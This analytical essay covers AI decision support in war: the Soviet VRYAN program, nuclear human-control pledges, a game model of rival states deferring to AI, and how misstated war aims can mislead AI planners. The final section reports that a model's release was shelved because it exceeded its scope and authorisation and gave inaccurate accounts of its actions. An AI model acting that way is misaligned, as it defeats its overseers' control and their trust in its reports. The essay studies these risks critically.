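Renic's objection is weaker against advice that states exactly what it predicts. An AI could give separate estimates, each with a range, for the chance of taking the capital within a month, the number of dead, and the chance of a functioning government five years later. For Libya, whether there would be a functioning government would have been a better question than whether NATO would win. Human advisers conceal just as much uncertainty with vague words such as "likely". But Renic also fears that leaders who are given a number will stop asking what a just peace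 would be and what it is worth, and better statistics cannot prevent that.

### The Soviet computer that measured the danger

Soviet leaders relied on a numerical estimate of this kind during the Cold War. In 1979 the Soviet Union created a computer program to estimate the risk of an American first strike, known as RYAN or VRYAN from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The main public source on how it worked is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the White House and that the U.S. government partly declassified in 2015.

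The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran the program, which combined military, political and economic indicators into one score for Soviet power, with American power set at 100. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* takes its main figures from the review. The database held over 40,000 weighted elements, and more than 200 KGB employees did nothing but enter new data. According to Business Insider, the Soviets believed a score of 60 or more was enough to deter an American first strike and 70 gave a desirable margin. Below 40, they would consider their country dangerously inferior. Soviet leaders based their view of the nuclear balance partly on this score.

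The result depended on the weights, as it did in the ranking of options for the theatre reserve. In an invented example, a Soviet Union with 80 per cent of America's military strength and 30 per cent of its economic strength would score a safe 60 if military strength counted for 60 per cent of the total, and a critical 40 if it counted for 20 per cent. The program also rested on the belief that the United States would be tempted to attack once the Soviet Union was weak enough. Data on steel output or missiles could help measure weakness, but no amount of it could show whether that belief was true.

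Officials can mislead a leader by reporting what they think he expects to hear. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later described how officers abroad reported alarming signs they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. An AI adviser cannot solve this problem if frightened officials choose its inputs.

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. An American review in 1990 concluded that the Soviet fear of attack had been real, that the Soviets had been "highly dependent on a computer model", and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to (National Security Archive, 2015). But a CIA analysis from December 1983, also published by the National Security Archive, held that Moscow was "playing up" the danger and did not expect a war soon. Two more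 American reviews agreed with the CIA in 1984, though the 1990 review found that the evidence did not justify such certainty, according to *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (The Strategist).

Historians still disagree, and nobody knows how much of the Soviet leaders' fear of a first strike came from the program. The leaders had it built because they already feared such an attack. It probably did more to confirm their fear than to create it, by turning a declining economy into a falling score with a threshold for danger.

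### What the nuclear promises leave out

Governments have gone furthest in limiting AI where the stakes are highest, in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller trace the main commitments:

- In 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would "maintain human control" over nuclear decisions.
- In September 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 61 states supported a non-binding Blueprint for Action. It calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions.
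- U.S. nuclear planning guidance from 2024 promises a human "in the loop" in similar terms.
- In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, and he published his report in June 2025. The process has drawn attention to these uses but did not set limits on AI advice to leaders.

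The word "informing" extends the Seoul and American texts to advice, but the texts require only that people take part. Suppose an AI summarises the warning data, ranks the responses and recommends one, and an officer passes the recommendation to the president, who approves it within minutes. A human has been involved throughout, but the president has still deferred to the AI. The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, so no one else has to agree. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders in this position may end up merely endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor check.

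Decisions to start a conventional war have even less protection. International talks have focused on weapons and the conduct of war. Erskine and Miller give several reasons why AI advice has been overlooked: software that drafts a memo does not look like a weapon, the same model may also do civilian work, cabinets deliberate in secret, and states guard their freedom to decide on war. The U.S.-led 2023 political declaration on military AI urges states to train users against automation bias, but it is not binding and does not specifically address heads of government.

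A promise that covered AI advice would have to govern how the leader's briefing papers are prepared as well as who signs the order. For example, a government could require that the leader receive at least one assessment from people who had not seen the AI's output, and that the leader write down a provisional judgement before reading the AI's. Any government could adopt these rules without a treaty, but its rivals could not verify that it was following them.

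## Would competition force rival militaries to defer to AI?

Competition will probably push rival militaries to drop human checks on AI where seconds decide the outcome, as in missile defence or an attack on computer networks. The pressure is weaker for campaigns and for decisions to go to war, because a commander who has days to act loses little by taking a few hours to judge a plan. The pressure could still become strong if governments overrate their AI or assume that a rival has already stopped checking its own.

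### Why humans in the loop might lose

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes the strongest case for giving up human control, in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He predicts that in wars after 2030 AI will entirely control operations, at least in the decisive early engagements. He also predicts that any military will lose if it keeps humans "in the loop", where the AI needs approval for each action, or "on the loop", where the AI acts unless a person intervenes.

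His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people. Even on cautious assumptions, he expects AGI by 2035, and he expects it to improve itself without human help. If AGI never arrives, he thinks armed forces could still train an AI that is nearly as good at war, because they have recorded enough exercises and simulations.

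In Lacey's scenario, AI agents attack the enemy's networks within seconds, and thousands of drone swarms follow. When a swarm loses a tenth of its drones on its first target, an agent reassigns the rest. Agents at the operational level move forces between regions, and if losses in the Taiwan Strait become too heavy, they may abandon operations there. That could mean abandoning Taiwan, so these agents would be making a strategic decision too. They would act within a commander's intent written before the war. Lacey thinks a side that slowed down to let a person intervene would have its forces "shattered".

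Lacey still wants people to decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war, but he thinks forces should be able to defend themselves without authorisation. He also accepts that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins, that the loser may refuse to give in, and that an AI may fail in situations outside its training. Soldiers would then have to fight for the ground. His argument for removing humans therefore applies mainly to the opening of a war.

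### Four premises

Lacey's conclusion holds only if AI plans better than human staffs, speed determines who wins, rivals are unwilling to hold back, and human checks do more harm than good.

Better planning alone is no reason to defer to an AI, because a staff can use its plans and still check them. Better planning also can't remove uncertainty. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that an AGI might identify the best possible gamble, but the outcome would still be uncertain. The paper names cyber operations as the most plausible area for an AGI to have a large advantage over humans.

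Lacey's case for speed starts from the OODA loop, which describes combat decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He expects AI to shrink the cycle to microseconds. Elise Annett, a research fellow at the U.S. National Defense University, also expects differences in the quality and speed of decisions to prove decisive. But in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026), she proposes keeping human control and moving the point where it applies as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. Under this design, which the essay does not test, people would approve the decisions that commit a state to a course of action, and would only supervise where the machine needs to act quickly.

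Planning is only part of the time it takes to make and carry out most campaign decisions. Suppose a human staff needs two days to plan the move of the two reserve divisions, an AI needs one hour, and the journey takes three days. The divisions arrive after 120 hours with human planning and after 73 with the AI. If the commander spends four hours judging the AI's plan, the divisions arrive after 77 hours, still 43 hours sooner than with human planning. A four-hour review would be too slow for a swarm already in the air, because the battle would end before the review did.

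The supply of weapons also limits what speed can achieve. Lacey imagines a first wave of millions of drones and a second of millions more. He estimates that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year, so two waves of two million would use up six months of its production. A richer country could build far more, but once its initial stocks ran out, the pace of fighting would depend on factories and shipping. Politics can matter as much, as in Iran, where thousands of quick US strikes did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

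Whether human review is worth keeping depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm a delay does. Suppose 5 per cent of an AI's plans contain a disastrous flaw that would do 100 units of damage, and a reviewer finds half of these flaws. Review then prevents 2.5 units of damage per plan on average. If the delay does 1 unit of harm per plan, and the reviewer's mistaken changes to good plans do another 0.5, the review is worth keeping. If the AI improves until only 1 per cent of its plans have such a flaw, review prevents 0.5 units of damage but still does 1.5 units of harm, so the military would do better without it. Review does more harm than good once the flaw rate falls below 3 per cent. In a drone battle, a delay might do 50 units of harm, and no realistic reviewer would prevent enough damage to justify that.

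These sums count only the reviewer's ability to catch errors in the AI's plan, but people may also notice when the aim itself has stopped making sense. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding the strategic environment, and that growing dependence on AI will make human involvement more important. The paper predates today's models, but Lacey agrees with part of its argument, since he wants officers to study war more deeply than ever so that they can write the AI's instructions.

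### A game between two states

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates when rivals would be unwilling to hold back from deferring to AI. Two equally strong states each choose whether to judge AI plans for themselves or defer. "Deferring" here includes delegating the decision, because in both cases nobody judges the plan independently.

- A state that defers alone gains an advantage, *a*, from acting faster, and its rival loses *a*. If both defer, the advantages cancel out.
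- A state that defers bears a failure cost, *c*, for the mistakes that a human check would have caught.
- Each state that defers also adds an escalation cost, *e*, to both states, because both have less time to recognise a false alarm or to negotiate.

Nobody has solved how to control escalation, or end a war, at superhuman speed. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez asked about this and thought there were no good answers.

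If only one state defers, it gets *a* − *c* − *e* and its rival gets −*a* − *e*. If both defer, each gets −*c* − 2*e*. If neither defers, each gets 0. The results for *a* = 5, *c* = 1 and *e* = 2 are below, with State A's first in each pair.

| | State B judges for itself | State B defers |
|---|---|---|
| **State A judges for itself** | 0, 0 | −7, 2 |
| **State A defers** | 2, −7 | −5, −5 |

State A does better by deferring whether State B judges for itself (2 rather than 0) or defers (−5 rather than −7). The gain from deferring is *a* − *c* − *e* in both cases, so deferring is dominant, meaning better whatever the rival does, exactly when *a* is greater than *c* + *e*. The same is true for State B, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states defer and get −5, although each would have got 0 if both had judged for themselves.

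If the failure cost *c* is 4, the pressure to defer disappears. A state that defers alone gets −1, so both states judge for themselves and get 0. A more reliable AI can therefore leave both states worse off. When the failure cost falls from 4 to 1, each state's result drops from 0 to −5, because each gains by deferring, which imposes the escalation cost on the other.

### What changes the result

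Governments act on what they believe about *a* and *c*, and they can be wrong. Suppose the true failure cost is 4, but a government trusts a vendor who puts it at 1. The government expects a payoff of 2 from deferring alone but gets −1. If its rival makes the same mistake, each gets −8. Governments are likely to underestimate the failure cost because a military can measure the AI's speed in any exercise but may discover its worst failures only in a war.

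Rivalry makes such errors more likely. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that competition can make a military less tolerant of deep evaluation and debate. A military that shortens its tests for fear of falling behind learns less about *c*, so it has less reason to slow down.

Secrecy about the rival's practice makes no difference in the game above, because deferring is either the better or the worse choice whatever the rival does. Secrecy matters if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose the leader gains only 2 and the laggard loses 5, while *c* is 1 and *e* is 2. A state that defers alone gets −1, so it has no reason to go first. But if its rival defers, it gets −5 by deferring too and −7 by holding out. Each state would then prefer to copy the other, but a state that cannot see what its rival does has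 to guess. With these numbers, it should defer if it thinks the chance that its rival has deferred is more than one in three. Two governments that would both prefer restraint could each defer out of suspicion.

Restraint is easier to sustain when states face the same choice repeatedly. If a state that catches its rival deferring will defer from then on, then with the first set of numbers, a state that cheats gains 2 per round until its rival notices and loses 5 in every later round. If each round counts half as much as the one before, cheating brings no net gain as long as the rival has at least a 40 per cent chance per round of noticing. If each round counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, a chance of about 4 per cent is enough. But if the opening battle decides the war, as Lacey expects, later rounds hardly count, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter cheating.

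The game leaves out domestic politics. Rulers who fear their generals, or who, like China's, want the party to keep control of the army, have a further reason not to let AI direct it. The game also treats deference as all or nothing, but a state could defer to AI on missile defence and keep its checks on campaigns, roughly as Annett proposes.

### Haste and restraint in earlier rivalries

On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany briefly hoped Britain would keep France out of the coming war, and he asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and the invasion went ahead in the west. After the war, the general who ran the railway section published a book arguing that the change had been possible. German planners believed any delay would be fatal, so they had prepared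 one intricate plan, and the Kaiser could not check what Moltke told him about it.

The race for the atomic bomb shows how a wrong belief about a rival can drive a weapons program. Scientists urged the United States to build the bomb because they feared Germany would build it first. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* compares Washington's current AGI policy to that race and argues that Washington misunderstands the competition with China.

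Rivals have also held back. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas and did not use it against each other on the battlefield, partly because each expected the other to reply in kind. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. When the Soviet Union built a radar that broke the treaty, American satellites found it, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to take it down. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded its weapons programme.

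States thus restrained themselves most reliably when they could see what a rival was doing or could punish it afterwards. But other states cannot observe from outside how much a country's commanders rely on AI advice.

### What officials say about pace

American officials disagree about how fast the military should adopt AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth thinks the Pentagon should be free to use AI for any lawful military purpose and opposes restrictions that could limit its use in battle, according to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. His under secretary for research, Emil Michael, believes the Pentagon has used too little AI and must now integrate it quickly. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. The translator's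 introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng in the Chinese military's newspaper, cites this recommendation as an example of how Americans use China as a reason to race. Such writing in either country can alarm planners in the other.

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads U.S. Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI to deliver lethal force. He could imagine AI helping to identify targets, but wanted operators to be confident that force would fall only where they intended. Melissa Johnson, an acquisition official in his command, described AI as a way to enhance operators' judgement without replacing it. Bradley was speaking about strikes, so we can't infer what he would think of an AI that planned a campaign.

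Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told National Herald that commanders want their missions to succeed, so they want both large-scale force and protection against friendly fire, civilian casualties and mistaken targets. This is a good reason to doubt that they would ignore the failure cost in the game. But much of the escalation cost falls on the enemy and on people outside the armed forces, so a commander who counted every risk to the mission could still defer to AI too readily from the point of view of both countries.

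Political leaders are supposed to weigh that wider harm, but President Trump has also made the competitive argument. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that before Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the United States would stay ahead of China. The speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguished the race against China from the race towards AGI and warned that "Conflating these races invites catastrophe." A state could beat its rival and still suffer from trusting an AI too early.

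### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially the risks of cyber, biological and chemical attack, and ensure its models do not break into other systems. An internal team and an independent evaluator each check that these controls work, and both report to a board committee.

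The accord is voluntary, and its signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies may later turn their standards into legislative proposals.

These commitments cover how companies build and release models, not how militaries use them. An evaluator might find that a model hacks systems without permission, but would have no reason to check whether officers read the model's plans before signing them. The accord could help indirectly if outside tests gave militaries a more accurate idea of how much harm a failure would do, and tests of planning under attack would help most. Palantir, which makes Maven, sent executives to the White House but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs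 met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

### The dialogue with China

Four days earlier, the White House had announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI development must always remain under human control. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

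A working channel would reduce the escalation cost. If a malfunctioning AI sent ships towards an enemy's coast, its government could explain the malfunction before the other side responded. But in the game, a lower escalation cost also makes deferring more attractive. Suppose *a* is 5, *c* is 3 and *e* is 2.5. Neither state defers, because *c* + *e* is greater than *a*, and each gets 0. If the channel cuts *e* to 1, both defer and each gets −5. Where states already defer, the channel helps both. If *c* is 1 and *e* falls from 2 to 1, each state's loss shrinks from 5 to 3. A channel is therefore more useful alongside a limit on deference than as a substitute for one.

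After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced what sounded like such a limit. He said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would be or how the two countries would apply them. Xi was more general, asking both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

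One of Bessent's phrases, a ban on autonomy in major military actions, would rule out most of Lacey's opening battle. The other, a rule that a human must be involved in launching an operation, would allow all of it, because Lacey wants a person to decide to start the war and the AI to fight it. Neither phrase would stop people from deferring to AI, and neither would the earlier nuclear promises.

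### Could a rival check?

An inspector cannot tell from a signed order whether the commander evaluated the plan. The inspector would need the headquarters' records of what the AI recommended, how long the commander took to approve it, and how often the staff changed the recommendations. No military would willingly show these records to an enemy, since they would reveal its plans and the situations in which its AI tends to make mistakes. A military could also keep false records, or change a setting on the first day of a war to let software that had only recommended moves start ordering them.

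Outside observers could still find some evidence of deference to AI in military exercises. If an army repeatedly redirected forces across a whole theatre within minutes of a surprise, its commanders had probably not weighed each move. A slow response would be much weaker evidence that they had, because an officer can wait for hours and then approve the orders without reading them.

Governments can more easily verify limits on the forces themselves. Under an agreement reached in Stockholm in 1986, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries had to give 42 days' notice of large exercises and accept inspections. Troops and tanks are hard to hide, so cheating was risky. If rivals kept their armies far enough apart that neither could attack within a day, a commander would lose little by spending four hours on a plan, and *a* would fall. Each government could then keep its human checks without having to trust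 that the other was doing the same. Limits of this kind would work less well for the weapons in Lacey's scenario, because inspectors cannot count drones in unmarked warehouses or see preparations for a cyber-attack.

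## How can war aims be stated so that an AI planner pursues the right ones?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine trained on war games might pursue "a nominal victory on points" even if the country did not survive, because the game's rules for victory might not match what the country wanted. He expected armed forces to use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. The machines would have to learn from games, since fighting enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. Wiener compared the danger to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a charm grants a wish for £200 and the money arrives as compensation for the death of the wisher's son.

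No current method of stating war aims removes the danger that an AI planner will pursue the wrong ones. Each leaves out something that the people who set the aims care about, and the omission does more harm as planners improve, because a stronger planner gets more of whatever the stated aim rewards.

### Where war aims come from

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued in *On War* (1832) that war continues policy by other means. Leaders fight for a political object, such as a province or the survival of an ally, and the value they place on it should determine how much they sacrifice and for how long. When the sacrifice exceeds that value, they should give up the object and make peace. Clausewitz also held that policy keeps shaping a war after it starts, since events change what is possible and how much sacrifice it will take.

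The aim of the Korean War changed twice within a year. In June 1950 the United States and its UN allies set out to drive North Korea's army out of the South. After a landing at Inchon in September routed that army, they tried to unite the whole peninsula. China then intervened, and by the following spring the United States was willing to settle for roughly the old border. An AI planner still following the original aim in October would have stopped at the border when its government wanted to go on. If it was still trying to unite Korea the next spring, it would have kept fighting China for a goal its government had dropped.

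Leaders also keep aims vague on purpose. Ministers who want different things can all vote to "restore security in the region", and allies can join without agreeing on what it means. Human staff officers ask what a minister means, or guess from what they know of the minister. An AI planner also has to act on a definite interpretation, which either a person or the AI must supply.

### Prompts, scores and learned preferences

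Designers can give an AI planner its aims in three ways, which they often combine. The simplest is a prompt. In tests of the U.S. Army's planning program, Goecks and Waytowich (*COA-GPT*, 2024) told the language model to move its forces over a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in a corner of the map. The prompt didn't explain what the objective was for. If the commander only wanted to protect a road, destroying every enemy unit might lose soldiers needlessly, but the model could not learn that from the prompt.

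A model can try to fill such gaps. In the South Korean design of Park and colleagues, a language model reads the operation order and lists the tasks stated there and those the mission implies. Commanders normally identify the implied tasks using their own judgement.

The gaps matter more when an AI agent acts on a prompt over time, because it breaks the goal into smaller goals and reorders them as events change. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) describes an agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", which would decide for itself what to watch, which threats to look for and how to arrange their interception. She argues that this moves judgement from people to the machine even though a person wrote the goal. Her paper concerns lethal strikes, but the same shift would occur in a campaign, where the smaller goals might include taking a port or starving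 a city. Subordinate officers also interpret their orders, but a commander has usually trained with them and can predict much of what they will do.

The second way is a scoring function, a formula that turns each plan into a number. Goecks and Waytowich's tests used one that gave a plan 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it neutralised, and took away 10 for each friendly unit that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed. The rules they list give no points for taking the objective. With 16 friendly units and 17 enemy ones, a plan in which all 16 crossed and the two sides then destroyed each other completely would score 160 + 170 − 160 = 170. If all 16 crossed and slipped past the defenders without a loss, the plan would score only 160. Gallitelli similarly warns that using such a score could mean overlooking a manoeuvre that avoids needless losses.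 The language model did not train on this score, so the flaw would do damage if a staff or a search program used the score to choose among plans.

Designers can also train an AI on people's preferences. Officers compare pairs of plans, and the AI learns to predict their choices. A common method scores each plan and uses the gap between two scores to predict how often people prefer the higher-scoring plan, by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 1 means that about 73 per cent prefer it. This spares officers from writing down what they value, which many people find hard. But the scores reflect whatever swayed the judges, so if officers favour plans that read confidently, the AI learns to write confidently. The AI also can't learn from their choices about trade-offs they never faced. If officers have compared only plans for land battles, their choices don't show how much risk of nuclear war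 they would accept to save a city.

### Body counts in Vietnam

People pursue bad measures too. In Vietnam, holding territory showed little about who was winning, so American leaders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. According to Gallitelli, units exaggerated enemy casualties and understated their own to please their superiors. Even an accurate count would have been a poor guide, because it did not show how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

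An AI that planned from those reports would have relied on a bad measure and false data. It would also have lacked information about the commanders' private doubts, which the official figures left out.

### What a score leaves out

A simple example shows how one omission can reverse a choice. Suppose a staff scores its plans for taking a province by this formula:

Score = 100 × share of the objective taken − casualties/100 − days

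The formula leaves out the risk that a third power will enter the war. The last two columns include this risk, with such a war valued at −500 points.

| Plan | Share taken | Casualties | Days | Score | Chance of wider war | Score with that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 2,000 | 20 | 55 | 10% | 5 |
| B | 80% | 1,000 | 30 | 40 | 1% | 35 |

Plan A scores 15 points higher than Plan B on the original formula. If the formula also subtracts 500 points multiplied by the chance of a wider war, A loses 50 points and B loses 5, so B scores 30 points higher.

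The formula also sets exchange rates that ministers may never have discussed. One point is worth 1 per cent of the province, 100 casualties or one day, so valuing a wider war at −500 treats it as equal to 50,000 casualties. Ministers don't need to agree on that figure to choose between these plans. B is better if they consider a wider war worse than losing about 167 points, or 16,700 casualties, as almost any minister would. But they do need believable estimates of the 10 per cent and 1 per cent chances of a wider war, which are much harder to get.

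A better planner makes the original formula more dangerous. Suppose an AI finds plan C, which goes through a neutral country and takes the whole province in 12 days with 1,500 casualties. C scores 73 on the original formula, well ahead of A, so an AI that maximises the formula chooses it. If C carries a 25 per cent chance of a wider war, its score with that risk included is −52. Adding the missing term fixes this case, but a war has many other effects that a formula might omit, such as refugees, lost trade, or a neighbour's decision to build nuclear weapons.

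### Turning a commander's intent into goals

Researchers have tried to translate a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, into goals and limits that software can use. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2022) used Risk, a board game in which players place troops on a map and fight for territory. Each of 230 participants placed 14 troops after two opponents had deployed. They then rated how much they wanted to pursue six goals, such as fighting battles, on a scale from −100 to 100, and picked up to eight constraints, such as keeping troops on a certain continent. Finally, they described their strategy in ordinary language. This produced 1,053 examples.

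The researchers trained a small language model to recover the goals and constraints from the descriptions. They tested it on 30 examples it had not seen, against 114 human readers and ChatGPT.

| Reader | Goals correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| Human readers | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The model sorted each goal's rating into one of five bands, so blind guessing would get about 1.2 goals right. Even the best reader missed more than half the goals in a game with 21 territories. The rating scale probably caused some of the errors, because two players can mean different things by a rating of 60. The human readers were online recruits, so trained officers might have done better. But the players filled in their goals before writing their descriptions, and Tambwekar and colleagues accept that this may have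 led them to echo the wording of the goals. If so, real orders would be harder to interpret.

Later work used the same examples with much stronger models. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025), a language model pairs each part of a strategy with a rule that a program can check. For example, the intent to reinforce a border is paired with a rule to place five troops on a particular territory. The planner then considers only moves that follow the rules. With all six language models tested, this method matched the players' own troop placements better than any rival method, though with GPT-5.2 the advantage was small (an error of 0.54, against 0.56 for the next best). In a separate trial, 18 players gave higher ratings, both for trust and for matching their strategy, to a version of the system that followed the strategy they had described than to versions that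 played only to win or worked against them.

Alrashedy and colleagues list three ways the method fails. The model may misread a constraint, impose one so strict that it eliminates good moves, or miss one because the player was vague. The first two are worrying in a planning staff, because officers would never see the plans that a mistaken rule had removed. Neither study shows that software can follow a player whose goals change during a game. Tambwekar and colleagues leave that to future work.

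In the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), Amar Marathe, who manages the COA-GPT programme, describes communicating intent clearly to machines across a team as a major scientific hurdle. At an exercise in California in July 2026, the laboratory tried letting leaders direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map. An arrow prevents some misunderstandings by showing where a column should go, but it cannot show why the column is going there or when it should stop.

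### Red lines and allies

A state's red lines are the limits it will not cross, such as attacking a neutral country. A scoring function can treat a red line as a penalty, but then a large enough gain will outweigh it. A hard rule instead removes every plan that crosses the line, as in the Risk experiments.

The law of war calls for both hard rules and weighing harm against military gain. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the gain, but it requires commanders to weigh the incidental harm of attacks on military targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for language models, likewise measures obedience to targeting law separately from tolerance of civilian harm.

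Hard rules work poorly for risks, because almost any plan carries some chance of a wider war. A government could instead limit the risk, but the limit has to apply to the whole campaign, because ten operations that each carry an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a wider war together carry an 18 per cent chance. Someone other than the planner should estimate the risk, since a planner searching for plans just under the limit will tend to find those whose risk it has underestimated.

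Allies have their own aims. An ally that supplies most of the soldiers for the province might count each casualty five times as heavily as its partner does. With that change to the original formula, plan A scores −25 for the ally and plan B scores 0, so the ally prefers B while its partner prefers A. Averaging the two countries' scores favours B by 20 to 15, but using the average is a political choice that neither government has made. Vague aims often hide such disagreements, and writing the formula would expose them, perhaps at a bad moment. If one ally wrote it alone, the other might fight for months towards an aim it had never accepted.

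### Ending the war

Wiener noticed that the draughts-playing machines of his day were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. They valued pieces and positions the same way throughout the game, although the endgame poses a different problem. A planner that kept using the scoring rule it had used during the fighting would have the same weakness when it was time to make peace.

Suppose the army follows plan A and loses 100 soldiers a day. On day 12 the enemy offers 70 per cent of the province in return for peace. Accepting scores 70 − 12 − 12 = 46 and fighting to the end scores 55, so the planner recommends fighting on. A minister might gladly give up the last quarter of the province to save 800 soldiers and get a settlement the enemy would keep, but the formula does not include the value of a settlement. A score that rewarded destroying command posts could be worse, because it would favour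 killing the people who could order a surrender.

Prussia's leaders disagreed about their aims in the 1866 war with Austria. After Prussia won the battle of Königgrätz, King Wilhelm and many of his generals wanted to press on towards Vienna. Otto von Bismarck, his chief minister, insisted on a quick and lenient peace because he feared that France would intervene and wanted Austria as a future friend. An AI planner given the aim of defeating the Austrian army would have recommended pressing on, as the generals did.

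The statement of aims should include the terms that leaders would accept and what they would give up for them. Leaders seldom know this in advance, and they have good reason to keep it secret, because an enemy who stole the list would hold out for the terms most favorable to its own side.

### Who may change the aim

In principle, a head of government or cabinet decides when a war's aims change. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces in Korea, in April 1951 after MacArthur had publicly opposed limits on the war. An AI planner would give a commander a less visible way to resist. If an officer cut the penalty for a wider war from 500 points to 100, plan A would score 45 and plan B 39, so the planner would choose A again. That would reverse the government's choice, and the resulting orders would look like any others.

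*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for AI agents in general, suggests a partial remedy. The system records each request with its goal, constraints, success criteria and the authority behind it. It never alters the original, saves later interpretations as new versions, and can ask a person when a request is ambiguous. A military version would let a cabinet see who had changed what, if ministers or their officials read the record.

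An aim can also change while the leader is out of reach. If the reserve divisions must move within hours and the planner has reason to think the government's aim has shifted, the safest rule is for it to prefer moves that serve both the old aim and the probable new one, and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Asking takes time, which is a disadvantage in battle. Wiener doubted that people could always correct a machine in time, because a fast one may finish its task before they understand what it is doing.

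### When an AI crosses a stated limit

An AI can also ignore a limit that its users have stated plainly. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop short, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

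An AI military planner would face the same tension. It is useless if it gives up at the first obstacle, but if it always finds a way around, it may send forces through a neutral country.

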